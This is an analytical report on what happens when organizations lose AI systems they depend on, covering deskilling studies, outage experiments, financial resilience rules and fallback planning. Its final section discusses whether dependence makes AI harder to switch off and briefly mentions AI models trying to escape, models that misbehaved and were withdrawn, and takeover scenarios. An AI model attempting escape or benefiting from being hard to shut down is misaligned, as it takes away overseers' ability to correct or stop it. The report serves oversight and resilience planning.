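
The argument fits some ways of losing an AI system better than others. When a supplier's servers fail, the handlers clear fewer claims, but the claims are no harder than usual. If the insurer turns off its labeling model because of the flood-damage errors, however, the handlers must both label new claims and search the old labels for mistakes, which probably takes more judgment than the original task.

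### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

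*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors used it on some days and not on others. The study compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

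| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. They found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients in the second period, compared with about 184 expected at the old rate.

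Whether AI caused the fall is much less certain. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the doctors might have had less time for each patient or been more tired. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this.

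The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common after 60. The drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, so they could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination.

The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. In randomized trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight points on average, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas slightly less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Deskilling could explain this if it outweighed the software's help, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also lower detection rates both with and without AI. The largest fall was at the center that had started with the highest rate, and some of that fall could be because the starting rate was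 unusually high by chance.

Osmani also questioned whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have picked up a habit of waiting for the software to draw a box around each suspicious spot. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was running.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, offered a more favorable interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practice that part less and pay more attention to others, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. This is harmless as long as the tool works, but the letter accepts that it becomes unsafe if a hospital does not maintain the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong. Three of the Polish study's researchers replied that they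 had meant their work to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question, and called for rigorous trials.

### What later colonoscopy studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reported a larger study from Norway. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimeters across.

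| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group of doctors did significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers could not show that any of the improvement lasted.

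Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harmful effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, staff would probably do worst at the start of an outage and improve during a long withdrawal.

The Norwegian results are not precise enough to rule out deskilling, though. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much, in which case losing it would have affected them little.

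The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another reassuring study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years. The editorial reports that the doctors' unaided detection did not decline and that the best detectors improved. But the study covered a single hospital center, the research team included developers of the software, and doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

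A later review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Experienced doctors may do worse without AI while they are still in the habit of using it, but nobody has shown that they lose the skill permanently.

### The first hours and days

People who expect AI help and then lose it may do worse than people who never had it. In a laboratory experiment presented at an information systems conference in 2026, 71 American undergraduates did timed reasoning and writing tasks. One group had no AI, another had ChatGPT throughout, and a third expected ChatGPT but lost it to a fake technical fault. The students who lost it wrote less and took longer than the group with no AI.

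The researchers then offered the students an AI model that they described as advanced but that gave wrong answers. Students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to replace their own answers with the model's. These results are preliminary and did not include the size of the differences. With about 24 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. The students were also answering test questions, so they had no established way of working to fall back on.

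Even so, the result suggests that a claims desk supervisor could check extra claims from the first few hours after an outage as a precaution, since the handlers will have a backlog and be glad to have the labeling model back.

People at work have more time and more ways to adapt than people in a laboratory test. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, to go without the models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants put off some tasks until the study ended and lowered their standards for others. One stopped trying to write perfect English in messages to a professor. Several underestimated how long their work would take, and one had to rearrange their schedule or work overtime.

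The participants were also reluctant to ask other people for help because they thought it would be a burden. Some who did ask found people more helpful than AI. An organization could make asking easier by naming a few experienced people for others to interrupt during an outage. Working alone gave participants a better understanding of what they had produced and a stronger sense that it was theirs.

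The diaries record what people felt and did, not how good their work was. They probably also missed some of the worst disruption, because people could choose whether to take part, as they can't in an outage. One participant said they would not have joined if they had had a coding assignment during those four days.

#### Outages as natural experiments

Real outages let economists study people who did not volunteer to work without AI. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) examined automated trading on Ethereum, a public ledger used for digital currencies and other assets. The ledger shows when someone releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could compare the two during outages at OpenAI and Anthropic.

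The table shows how many operators released new programs around an eight-hour outage, compared with normal.

| | Operators releasing a new program |
|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 33% below normal |
| One day later | 18% below normal |
| Two days later | 34% below normal |
| Three days later | 23% above normal |

The changes one and three days later could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures mean developers lost releases equal to 85% of a normal day's over the first three days and regained 23% on the fourth. The fall two days later makes sense because writing and testing a program takes time, so an early interruption delays a release planned for later in the week.

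Programs that were already running kept trading normally in the two most common strategies. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral, a third kind of trade, were less frequent during outages, and Wu could not establish why. The ledger does not show who used AI. But the same operators released other kinds of programs at nearly their usual rate, which makes a general slowdown less likely.

An organization that uses AI to build software may notice few problems on the day of an AI outage. Its customers can still use the existing software, but repairs and new features fall behind.

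Stock investors also seem to do less during outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume fell significantly when ChatGPT was down. The effect was stronger for companies with news just before or during the outage, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Investors who can't get help interpreting the news may wait, which is less harmful for them than it would be for the claims desk.

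Customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages, according to research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that Wu cites. They had apparently learned better ways of working from the assistant. This is the opposite of deskilling, and it may be more likely when a tool suggests answers that a person reads and uses than when it does the task out of sight.

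#### Italy's ChatGPT ban

An early test came on April 1, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted until late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses the public activity of more than 36,000 GitHub users to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain during the first four working days of the ban.

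Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers produced about as much as before overall but did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did better. Over the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to produce anything on a given day, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute this to ChatGPT often giving wrong answers to programming questions, which beginners took longer to notice and correct.

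This is weak evidence about losing AI now. ChatGPT was only four months old when it was banned, so few programmers could have lost skills because of it. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot and other chatbots, or get around the ban with software that hid their location. The finding also differs from that of an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which reported that the ban had briefly reduced productivity. Models have since become far better at programming, and a company like Anthropic is unlikely to expect its junior engineers to produce more without them.

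#### Developers who would rather wait

People may also avoid working without AI even when they can. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

In February 2026 METR reported difficulties with a follow-up study using newer tools. Some developers did not want to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they might have to work without AI. The results were hard to interpret because the missing tasks were probably ones where AI would have helped most.

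The developers who were unwilling to work without AI may still have had the skills to do so. The 2025 result suggests that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. On the first day of an outage, though, the task is delayed whether people are unwilling or unable to do it. A manager can overcome reluctance by telling people which tasks are urgent, but that will not be enough if they have lost the skill or never had it.

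### Skills that new staff never learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), two Anthropic researchers, Shen and Tamkin, tested how AI affects learning. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and had finished the tasks only slightly faster.

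The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill people need when AI-written code breaks and the AI is unavailable. But participants who asked the assistant to explain things generally learned more than those who let it write everything. The quiz came soon after a single short exercise, so it doesn't measure how much a programmer would learn over a year on the job.

Two participants in Oh and colleagues' diary study seemed to be in the position Bainbridge predicted for later generations. One called themself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The other had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and did not expect to be able to. They may never have learned the skills they lacked, so a refresher course designed for experienced staff might not help them.

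*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors. One possible reason the result differs from those in programming is that a trainee doctor using AI still moves the camera and examines the screen, while a programmer can paste in finished code and skip the task entirely.

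Rohde's argument is about whole firms. AI output looks finished, so managers conclude they need fewer people and hire fewer beginners. The firm keeps producing as much as before, but fewer people will understand its systems in ten years. Rohde offers this as a theory, without new data to test it, but it would explain why managers might not notice the problem until the AI failed.

The insurer could easily miss a decline in how many claims its desk can clear without AI. It plans on each of its 30 handlers clearing 12 a day unaided, or 360 in total. If ten have since been replaced by people who have always used AI and can clear only six each without it, the desk can now clear only 300. With AI, it still clears all 600, so its daily figures haven't changed.

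In an outage, the backlog would now grow by 300 claims a day instead of 240. After two days, 600 claims would be waiting, which is two days' work at the new unaided pace and the longest the insurer lets policyholders wait. It can therefore tolerate losing the AI for only two working days, down from three. The same thing would happen if nobody had left but each person's unaided pace had slipped from 12 claims a day to ten.

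### Practice without AI

The usual remedy is to have people regularly do some of the work unaided. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practice in a simulator if that was impractical.

Some of the best evidence comes from aviation. In *Flying the needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to land by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. A senior handler who wrote excellent letters for 20 years might therefore need practice as much as a newer colleague does.

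Practice also has to cover the right skills. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots and found that most could still control the aircraft and read its instruments well, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

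For a claims handler, typing a letter might be like controlling the aircraft, and noticing that a police report contradicts the photographs might be like tracking its position. A practice session that covers only drafting letters would miss the second skill, which handlers are more likely to have lost.

In colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI turned off, and another letter on the Polish study recommends similar sessions for trainees. Neither letter cites a trial showing that such sessions preserve doctors' skills. If the software helps, doctors doing routine work without it will miss some adenomas they would otherwise have found. A hospital could reduce that risk by using simulators or recorded examinations instead.

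The insurer's handlers can practice on real claims with little loss of output. If each handler works one day in 20 without AI and handles 12 claims that day instead of 20, the desk handles 240 fewer claims a month out of 12,000, or 2%. The desk has no spare capacity, so it would need about 0.6 of an extra handler to make up the difference. Spreading the practice days across the month would keep a backlog from building up on any one day.

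The practice days would also show how many claims each handler can clear without AI. For the same reason, van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately. If the newer handlers clear six claims a day, the insurer can train them or shorten its impact tolerance before an outage.

During individual practice, a handler who gets stuck can ask a colleague who still has AI, so the insurer also needs an occasional drill in which the whole desk loses the system at once. Some regulated firms are legally required to run some form of this test. Staff who are warned a week ahead may save the easy claims for that day. A drill that starts without notice on an ordinary morning, with a supervisor ready to stop it if urgent claims begin to pile up, would give a better idea of the first few hours of a real outage.

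## Rules that require exit plans and working fallbacks

Financial regulation goes further than most law in making organizations prepare to lose a supplier. In the European Union and Britain, a bank or insurer must plan for the loss, test the plan and be ready to show its regulator the results. The rules predate most firms' use of language models, but they apply to any technology that an essential service depends on.

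### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's main law on the subject is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. Under the European Union's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), a firm that buys technology from outside remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations, so a bank can't excuse a failed service by saying its model supplier was down.

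The bank has to keep a register of its technology contracts and mark the ones that support critical or important functions. The register also lists the main subcontractors for those functions, so it should show when two model suppliers rent from the same cloud company.

DORA also sets minimum contract terms. The bank must be able to get its data back in a usable format if the supplier goes bankrupt or the contract ends. When the service supports an important function, the supplier must also allow inspections, test its own contingency plans, and keep the service running for a transition period after termination so that the bank can move to a replacement. A small bank may find it hard to get these terms from a large AI developer. The terms also can't override the law. In June 2026, Anthropic could not have kept Fable 5 running for a European bank without a US license, even if it had promised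 a transition period.

The bank must test its continuity plans at least once a year. For important functions, it also needs an exit strategy that allows for possible failure or deterioration at the supplier, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The bank must identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to them and test that plan sufficiently. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers.

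### The British method

British regulators base their rules on the services a bank provides rather than on its contracts. A bank must identify its important business services, meaning those whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. It must set an impact tolerance for each one and list the people, technology and other resources the service needs. Then it must test whether it could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Since March 31, 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in such scenarios.

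The bank can keep the service going with people, an older program or another model, as long as customers get what they need in time. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, also expects the bank to have a plan for a "stressed exit" from important suppliers, for example when a supplier fails.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that a tolerance measured only in time misses silent failures, such as a credit model that still scores every application on time but has become less accurate. Shelby proposes also setting a limit on errors and regularly testing the model on cases whose answers the bank already knows.

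British rules already allow this, because they define an impact tolerance by length of time "in addition to any other relevant metrics". Measuring the errors is harder. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), only about half the firms that answered the detailed questions reported ongoing monitoring of their AI, according to DIGIT. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is especially difficult when a bank rents a model that the supplier can change without notice.

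### A stolen-card service, step by step

A hypothetical bank has customers in Dublin and London, who use its app to report stolen cards and payments they didn't make. During the day it receives 300 reports an hour. A rented language model reads each message, asks questions, blocks the card and opens a case. The model completes 240 reports an hour and passes the other 60 to a team of 20 people, who can each handle six an hour.

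The bank classes this as an important service under both regimes, because a thief can empty an account in an afternoon. It lists what the service depends on: the model, the model supplier's cloud company, the app's login and the team. While making the list, it finds an old form for blocking a card without AI. Its developers were planning to remove the form.

Next the bank sets its tolerances. No customer should wait more than two hours to have a card blocked, and the model should misfile no more than one theft report in 200. Each morning the bank sends the model 200 old reports with known answers, and it switches to the fallback if the model gets more than three wrong. At the permitted error rate, the test would cause a false alarm about once every 50 days.

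The bank can then calculate how long an outage it could tolerate. Without the model or the form, all 300 reports an hour would go to a team that can handle 120. After 3 hours and 20 minutes, 1,000 reports would have arrived, the team would have handled 400, and the next customer in line would have been waiting for two hours. Claude's outage of September 3, which lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes, would have fallen just within the limit. A continuous outage as long as the seven and a half hours of intermittent errors in March 2026 would have exceeded it.

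Handling every report by hand would take 50 people, 30 more than the bank has on shift. Keeping the old form is much cheaper. If 180 customers an hour can block their own cards with it, the team can handle the other 120 for as long as necessary.

To check this assumption, the bank turns the model off one weekday morning. Only 120 customers an hour find the form, because it is three menus deep. The other 180 an hour go to the team, so six hours into a real outage, someone would have been waiting two hours. The developers move the form to the app's front page, and the bank repeats the test.

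Finally, the bank writes its exit plan. It expects to need 30 working days to install and check another supplier's model, so the form and the team have to keep working for six weeks. But with 120 reports an hour, the team has no spare staff to cover illness or holidays. The bank therefore trains ten people from other departments to help. It also asks the supplier for a transition period, but does not count on getting one.

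### Shelby's tiers of dependence

Shelby sorts a firm's uses of AI by how critical they are and how easily the firm could manage without them. A use is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model in acceptable time, "degradable" if it could fall back on people or simpler software, and "irreducible" if it could do neither. The two criteria combine into four tiers, shown here with examples from the hypothetical bank.

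| Tier | Example at the bank | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical, no workable fallback | The card service, if the bank scraps the form and most of the team | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
| 2. Critical, with a fallback or substitute | The card service now | Set a tolerance for running without the model, and rehearse |
| 3. Not critical, no fallback | A tool that finds patterns in years of customer complaints | Watch that no critical service comes to rely on it |
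| 4. Not critical, easy to replace | A tool that summarizes meetings | Normal monitoring |

A use can change tiers without any change to the software. In Shelby's example, a customer-service assistant is in Tier 2 because the firm still has a contact center that can take over. If the firm cuts the contact center's staff, it may move the assistant toward Tier 1 without noticing.

The same could happen with the card service. Ten people can handle the 60 reports an hour that the model passes on, so a manager could halve the team to ten and see no difference in the daily figures. In an outage, even if the form worked, 120 reports an hour would reach a team that could handle 60. After four hours, someone would have waited two hours, whereas the full team could have kept up indefinitely.

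Shelby also recommends assessing together everything that depends on one supplier. Suppose the bank uses the same model to check documents from new customers, and the fallback plan for that service relies on the card team. Both plans might pass separate tests, but a failure at the supplier would require the same 20 people to do two jobs at once. The bank needs at least one test that simulates losing the supplier altogether.

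The tiers help organize decisions, but Shelby presents no measurements of how well they work. The boundaries between them also depend on judgments, such as how much time is "acceptable". A service's tolerance for delay helps with that judgment, because a replacement that takes 30 days is too slow for a service that can be delayed by only two hours.

### Does a fallback without staff satisfy the rules?

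Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A control is a measure that reduces a risk. Human oversight counts as a control only if the people are available, can still do the work without AI, and practice it often enough. If the firm has let the manual process disappear, Shelby considers the fallback fictional and the dependence irreducible, whatever the firm has documented.

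For important services, the rules mostly require fallbacks that work in practice. A British bank must be able to stay within its tolerance for disruption, and it couldn't do that with a plan that depends on people who have left. EU rules under DORA require continuity tests to challenge the plan's assumptions and check whether staff can respond adequately. A bank with only a written plan would fail both requirements if it or its supervisor looked closely.

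It is less certain that anyone examines these plans closely. Banks design many of their own scenarios, and a tabletop discussion can show that a plan is sensible but not that 20 people can handle 120 reports an hour. A bank might also have chosen a four-hour outage as its severe scenario. After the 19-day suspension of Fable 5, it would be hard to argue that losing a model for weeks is implausible.

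The rules are also looser than Shelby's standard for people, because a bank can meet them with a second model and no manual process. A bank that does this should test for failures that affect both models at once, such as both refusing the same requests.

Less important systems face fewer demands. In the British survey, firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems had risen, according to Wraight. These ratings suggest that most systems get lighter treatment, but a firm's rating is different from the legal test for an important service. Lighter treatment is sensible for a meeting summarizer, provided someone checks the rating when people start using the tool for something else.

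The consultancy PwC gives similar advice in *Rising to the AI resilience challenge* (2026). It recommends rehearsed fallbacks and asks what a firm would do if a supplier stopped supporting the AI behind a core part of its business. PwC sells help with such planning, so its agreement adds little to the evidence. The best support for Shelby's claim comes from people who had alternatives but had not practiced using them, such as the health department employees who lost their chats and code when Claude disappeared in an evening.

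### Oversight of critical suppliers

A single bank can't see how many others use the same supplier. Both regimes therefore let the authorities designate and directly supervise suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms.

The EU published its first list of critical ICT providers to the financial sector on November 18, 2025. Supervisors chose the companies partly by using the registers that firms keep under DORA, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 companies include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

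Britain designated its first critical third parties in July 2026, choosing Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Five more, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, followed on November 17 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is primarily an AI model developer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models through their clouds, but British oversight covers only specific services that many financial firms depend on, so designating a company does not mean regulators supervise its models.

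Members of Parliament had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank of England in April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that an AI supplier could qualify for designation if its failure would threaten financial stability. Breeden wrote that financial firms did not then appear to be using advanced AI in ways that posed such a risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly.

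By November the Bank of England was more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI was making cyber and operational risks more prominent and linking financial firms more closely through shared technology and suppliers. It also cited recent incidents as evidence of how hard AI agents are to control. Wraight reported that 40% of surveyed firms rated critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within three years.

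Britain took 18 months after its rules came into force to begin overseeing its first supplier. If it waits to designate an AI model company until that company's failure would threaten the financial system, the company could go unsupervised for a long time afterward. There is still a reasonable case for waiting, because few financial firms let AI agents make payments or trades, and designating a supplier whose failure would be merely inconvenient would waste supervisors' time. The Treasury could start collecting the evidence now and decide later.

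A designated supplier in Britain must manage the risks to its critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). It must also prepare to end a service in an orderly way, which includes returning firms' data and, where possible, helping them move. This last duty would help banks that depend on a model its developer wants to retire, but it would help much less if a foreign government ordered the developer to stop providing the model with only hours' notice.

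Banks also keep their own duties when a technology provider is designated. Firms still need to know what they depend on, test how they would cope and review their exit arrangements, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's note *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

Under DORA, national authorities can, as a last resort, require a bank to suspend or end its use of a critical supplier that has not dealt with serious risks. Before doing so, they must consider whether stopping would endanger the bank's operations and give the bank time to carry out its exit strategy, which it should already have tested.

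Regulators are also running larger exercises. In October 2026 a British industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank will include advanced AI in its 2027 resilience stress test. Business Quarter describes that scenario as mainly about sophisticated attacks and the disruption they cause, so a bank could do well in the test without learning what happens when its supplier withdraws a model.

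### How the EU AI Act stops a system

The EU's AI Act covers all industries and deals mainly with whether an AI system is safe and fair. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness, price life or health insurance, or help decide who receives public benefits. The bank's stolen-card service and the insurer's motor claims desk would probably not count as high-risk.

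The Act provides several ways to stop a high-risk system:

- A supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.
- The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.
- An organization using a system must suspend it if it has reason to think that normal use could endanger people's health, safety or rights, and must inform the supplier and the authorities.
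- National authorities can order a supplier to correct, withdraw or recall a system by a deadline.

In the Act, to "withdraw" a system means to keep it from reaching new users, which is narrower than the word's meaning in the cases described so far. Taking a system away from existing users or disabling it is called a recall.

If the EU's revised timetable stands, most of these duties are not yet in force. They were originally due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On May 7, 2026, EU negotiators agreed to defer them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Shelby noted in July that the deferral still needed formal adoption and that the original dates would apply without it.

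The Act requires very little planning for what happens after a system stops. It mentions backups as one way to make the system itself more robust, and a "safe state" should prevent a machine from stopping partway through something dangerous. But it doesn't require a bank that turns off its credit model to have enough loan officers to assess the applications. The bank has that obligation only if lending is important enough to fall under DORA.

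This makes sense in a product safety law, where a supplier's main duty is to remove the danger. But that can be insufficient, as in the Philips recall, where some patients needed the faulty machines to breathe. The AI Act's phrase "as appropriate" gives a supplier some room to repair a system instead of removing it. Requiring suppliers to ask beforehand which customers could not safely stop using a system would help customers more.

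Another EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, partly fills the gap by requiring organizations in sectors such as energy, water and health care to plan for business continuity. But it focuses on security and disruption to computer systems, so an organization could comply without rehearsing what it would do if a supplier lawfully withdrew a model.

### US federal guidance

The White House's Office of Management and Budget addressed similar problems in two memos to federal agencies in April 2025. The first covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet minimum standards for testing, monitoring and human oversight. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact system that does not meet them, unless it has a waiver.

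The second memo, on buying AI, tells agencies to avoid becoming locked in to one supplier by negotiating terms on who owns the data, how the agency can move data and models elsewhere, and how the supplier will pass on what it knows. These terms make it easier to leave a supplier, but they don't ensure that anything is ready to replace the system when the agency does.

Neither memo applies to national security systems, which include the classified networks where the Pentagon finished removing Claude about a month late. The government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is closer to the financial rules. It advises organizations to assign responsibility for deactivating systems that don't work as intended, to phase out old systems safely, and to have contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers. Organizations can ignore this advice without penalty unless another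 rule or a contract requires them to follow it.

The main rules differ much more in how they treat the work left behind than in whether they allow someone to stop the AI.

| | Who can stop the AI? | Must the user be able to carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | The firm, or supervisors as a last resort for critical suppliers | Yes, for critical or important functions |
| British financial rules | Mainly the firm | Yes, within the impact tolerance for important services |
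| EU AI Act | The supplier, the user or national authorities | No general duty |
| US federal memos | The agency | No set standard, though it must discontinue safely |

Proposed emergency shutdown powers would add another way to stop AI systems, and so another reason to have a fallback.

The gap matters most outside finance. An EU city might use AI to assess 1,000 applications for housing benefit a week, with only enough assessors left to handle 400 without it. If the city had to suspend the system because it discriminated against some applicants, the backlog would grow by 600 a week, reaching 6,000 households after ten weeks. The AI Act would require the city to stop using the system but not to keep more assessors. The city could still adopt the British method voluntarily by deciding how long a household can bear to wait, then turning the system off for a day to see how far its assessors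 fall short.

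## Whether dependence makes an AI system harder to switch off

The manager of that city's housing office would have full legal authority to suspend the AI system and could do it in minutes. But the manager would know that every week without it would leave another 600 households waiting. If the evidence of discrimination was at all unclear, the manager would be tempted to ask for one more study first.

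The argument that dependence makes an AI system harder to switch off generalizes from cases where an organization suddenly loses a system it relies on. As an organization relies on an AI system, it lets its other ways of doing the work decline. It still has the authority and the technical means to switch the system off, but doing so becomes more disruptive each year, until people choose to leave it on despite good evidence of danger, even if the system does nothing to resist.

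### Who makes the argument

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the most direct case that dependence makes an AI system harder to switch off, in a part of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about ordinary services such as finance, medicine and logistics. They argue that an organization may have legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. In their view, the practical ability to take the work back matters more than the formal right to do so. They don't think this outcome is inevitable, since independent fallbacks, experienced staff and tested plans all make the system easier to stop. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often dependence has kept a dangerous system running.

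Fallbacks might decline without anyone intending it. Rohde describes firms that hire fewer people once they have AI. Wages are among a firm's most visible costs, so the savings quickly improve its accounts. Rohde adds that when governments treat AI as a contest between nations, caution becomes harder to defend politically.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to whole societies. Organizations that replace people with AI gain an advantage over those that don't, so each has a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer to slow down. By the same logic, an organization that switches its AI off puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that keep theirs running.

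Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked a narrower question in a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* Shlegeris was not confident that it would, because the model would be very valuable to its developer by then, skeptics in the company could explain the incident away, and stopping might let competitors get ahead.

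OpenAI did stop using models that had misbehaved in the summer of 2026, which is some evidence against this pessimism. But this was an easy case, because the models had no customers and few employees had built much around them.

### When stopping is worth the cost

A simple decision rule can show how a weak fallback might keep a dangerous system running. It is only an illustration, and all the figures are invented. An organization should stop the system when

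**probability of serious harm × size of the harm > cost of stopping**

The cost of stopping an AI system is the daily value that the fallback cannot replace, multiplied by the number of days without the system, plus the cost of switching.

Suppose a fault could cause $100 million of harm, and the organization would need 20 days to find and fix it. The system produces $1 million of value a day, and switching costs another $1 million.

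| Share of the value that the fallback keeps | Cost of a 20-day stop | Stop if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | 1% |
| 80% | 20 × $0.2 million + $1 million = $5 million | 5% |
| 30% | 20 × $0.7 million + $1 million = $15 million | 15% |
| None | $21 million | 21% |

If two firms use equally dangerous AI systems, and engineers put the probability of harm at 10% for each, the firm whose fallback keeps 80% of the system's value should switch its system off, while the firm whose fallback keeps 30% should keep its system running.

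By this rule, carrying on is not necessarily reckless. Some patients with recalled Philips ventilators were right to keep using them, because stopping would have been worse. If the firm with the weak fallback made a mistake, it was probably earlier, when it cut staff or let their skills decline. Every ten percentage points lost from its fallback add $2 million to the cost of a 20-day stop, which raises the probability the firm needs to justify stopping by two percentage points.

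The interruption would have to be much longer before the cost became so high that nobody would ever stop. With a fallback that keeps 30%, a stop costs more than $100 million after about 141 days, and beyond that the rule would not justify stopping even if harm were certain. One contractor expected replacing a system at the Pentagon to take 12 to 18 months. If users had to stop before the replacement was ready, the interruption would last well beyond 141 days.

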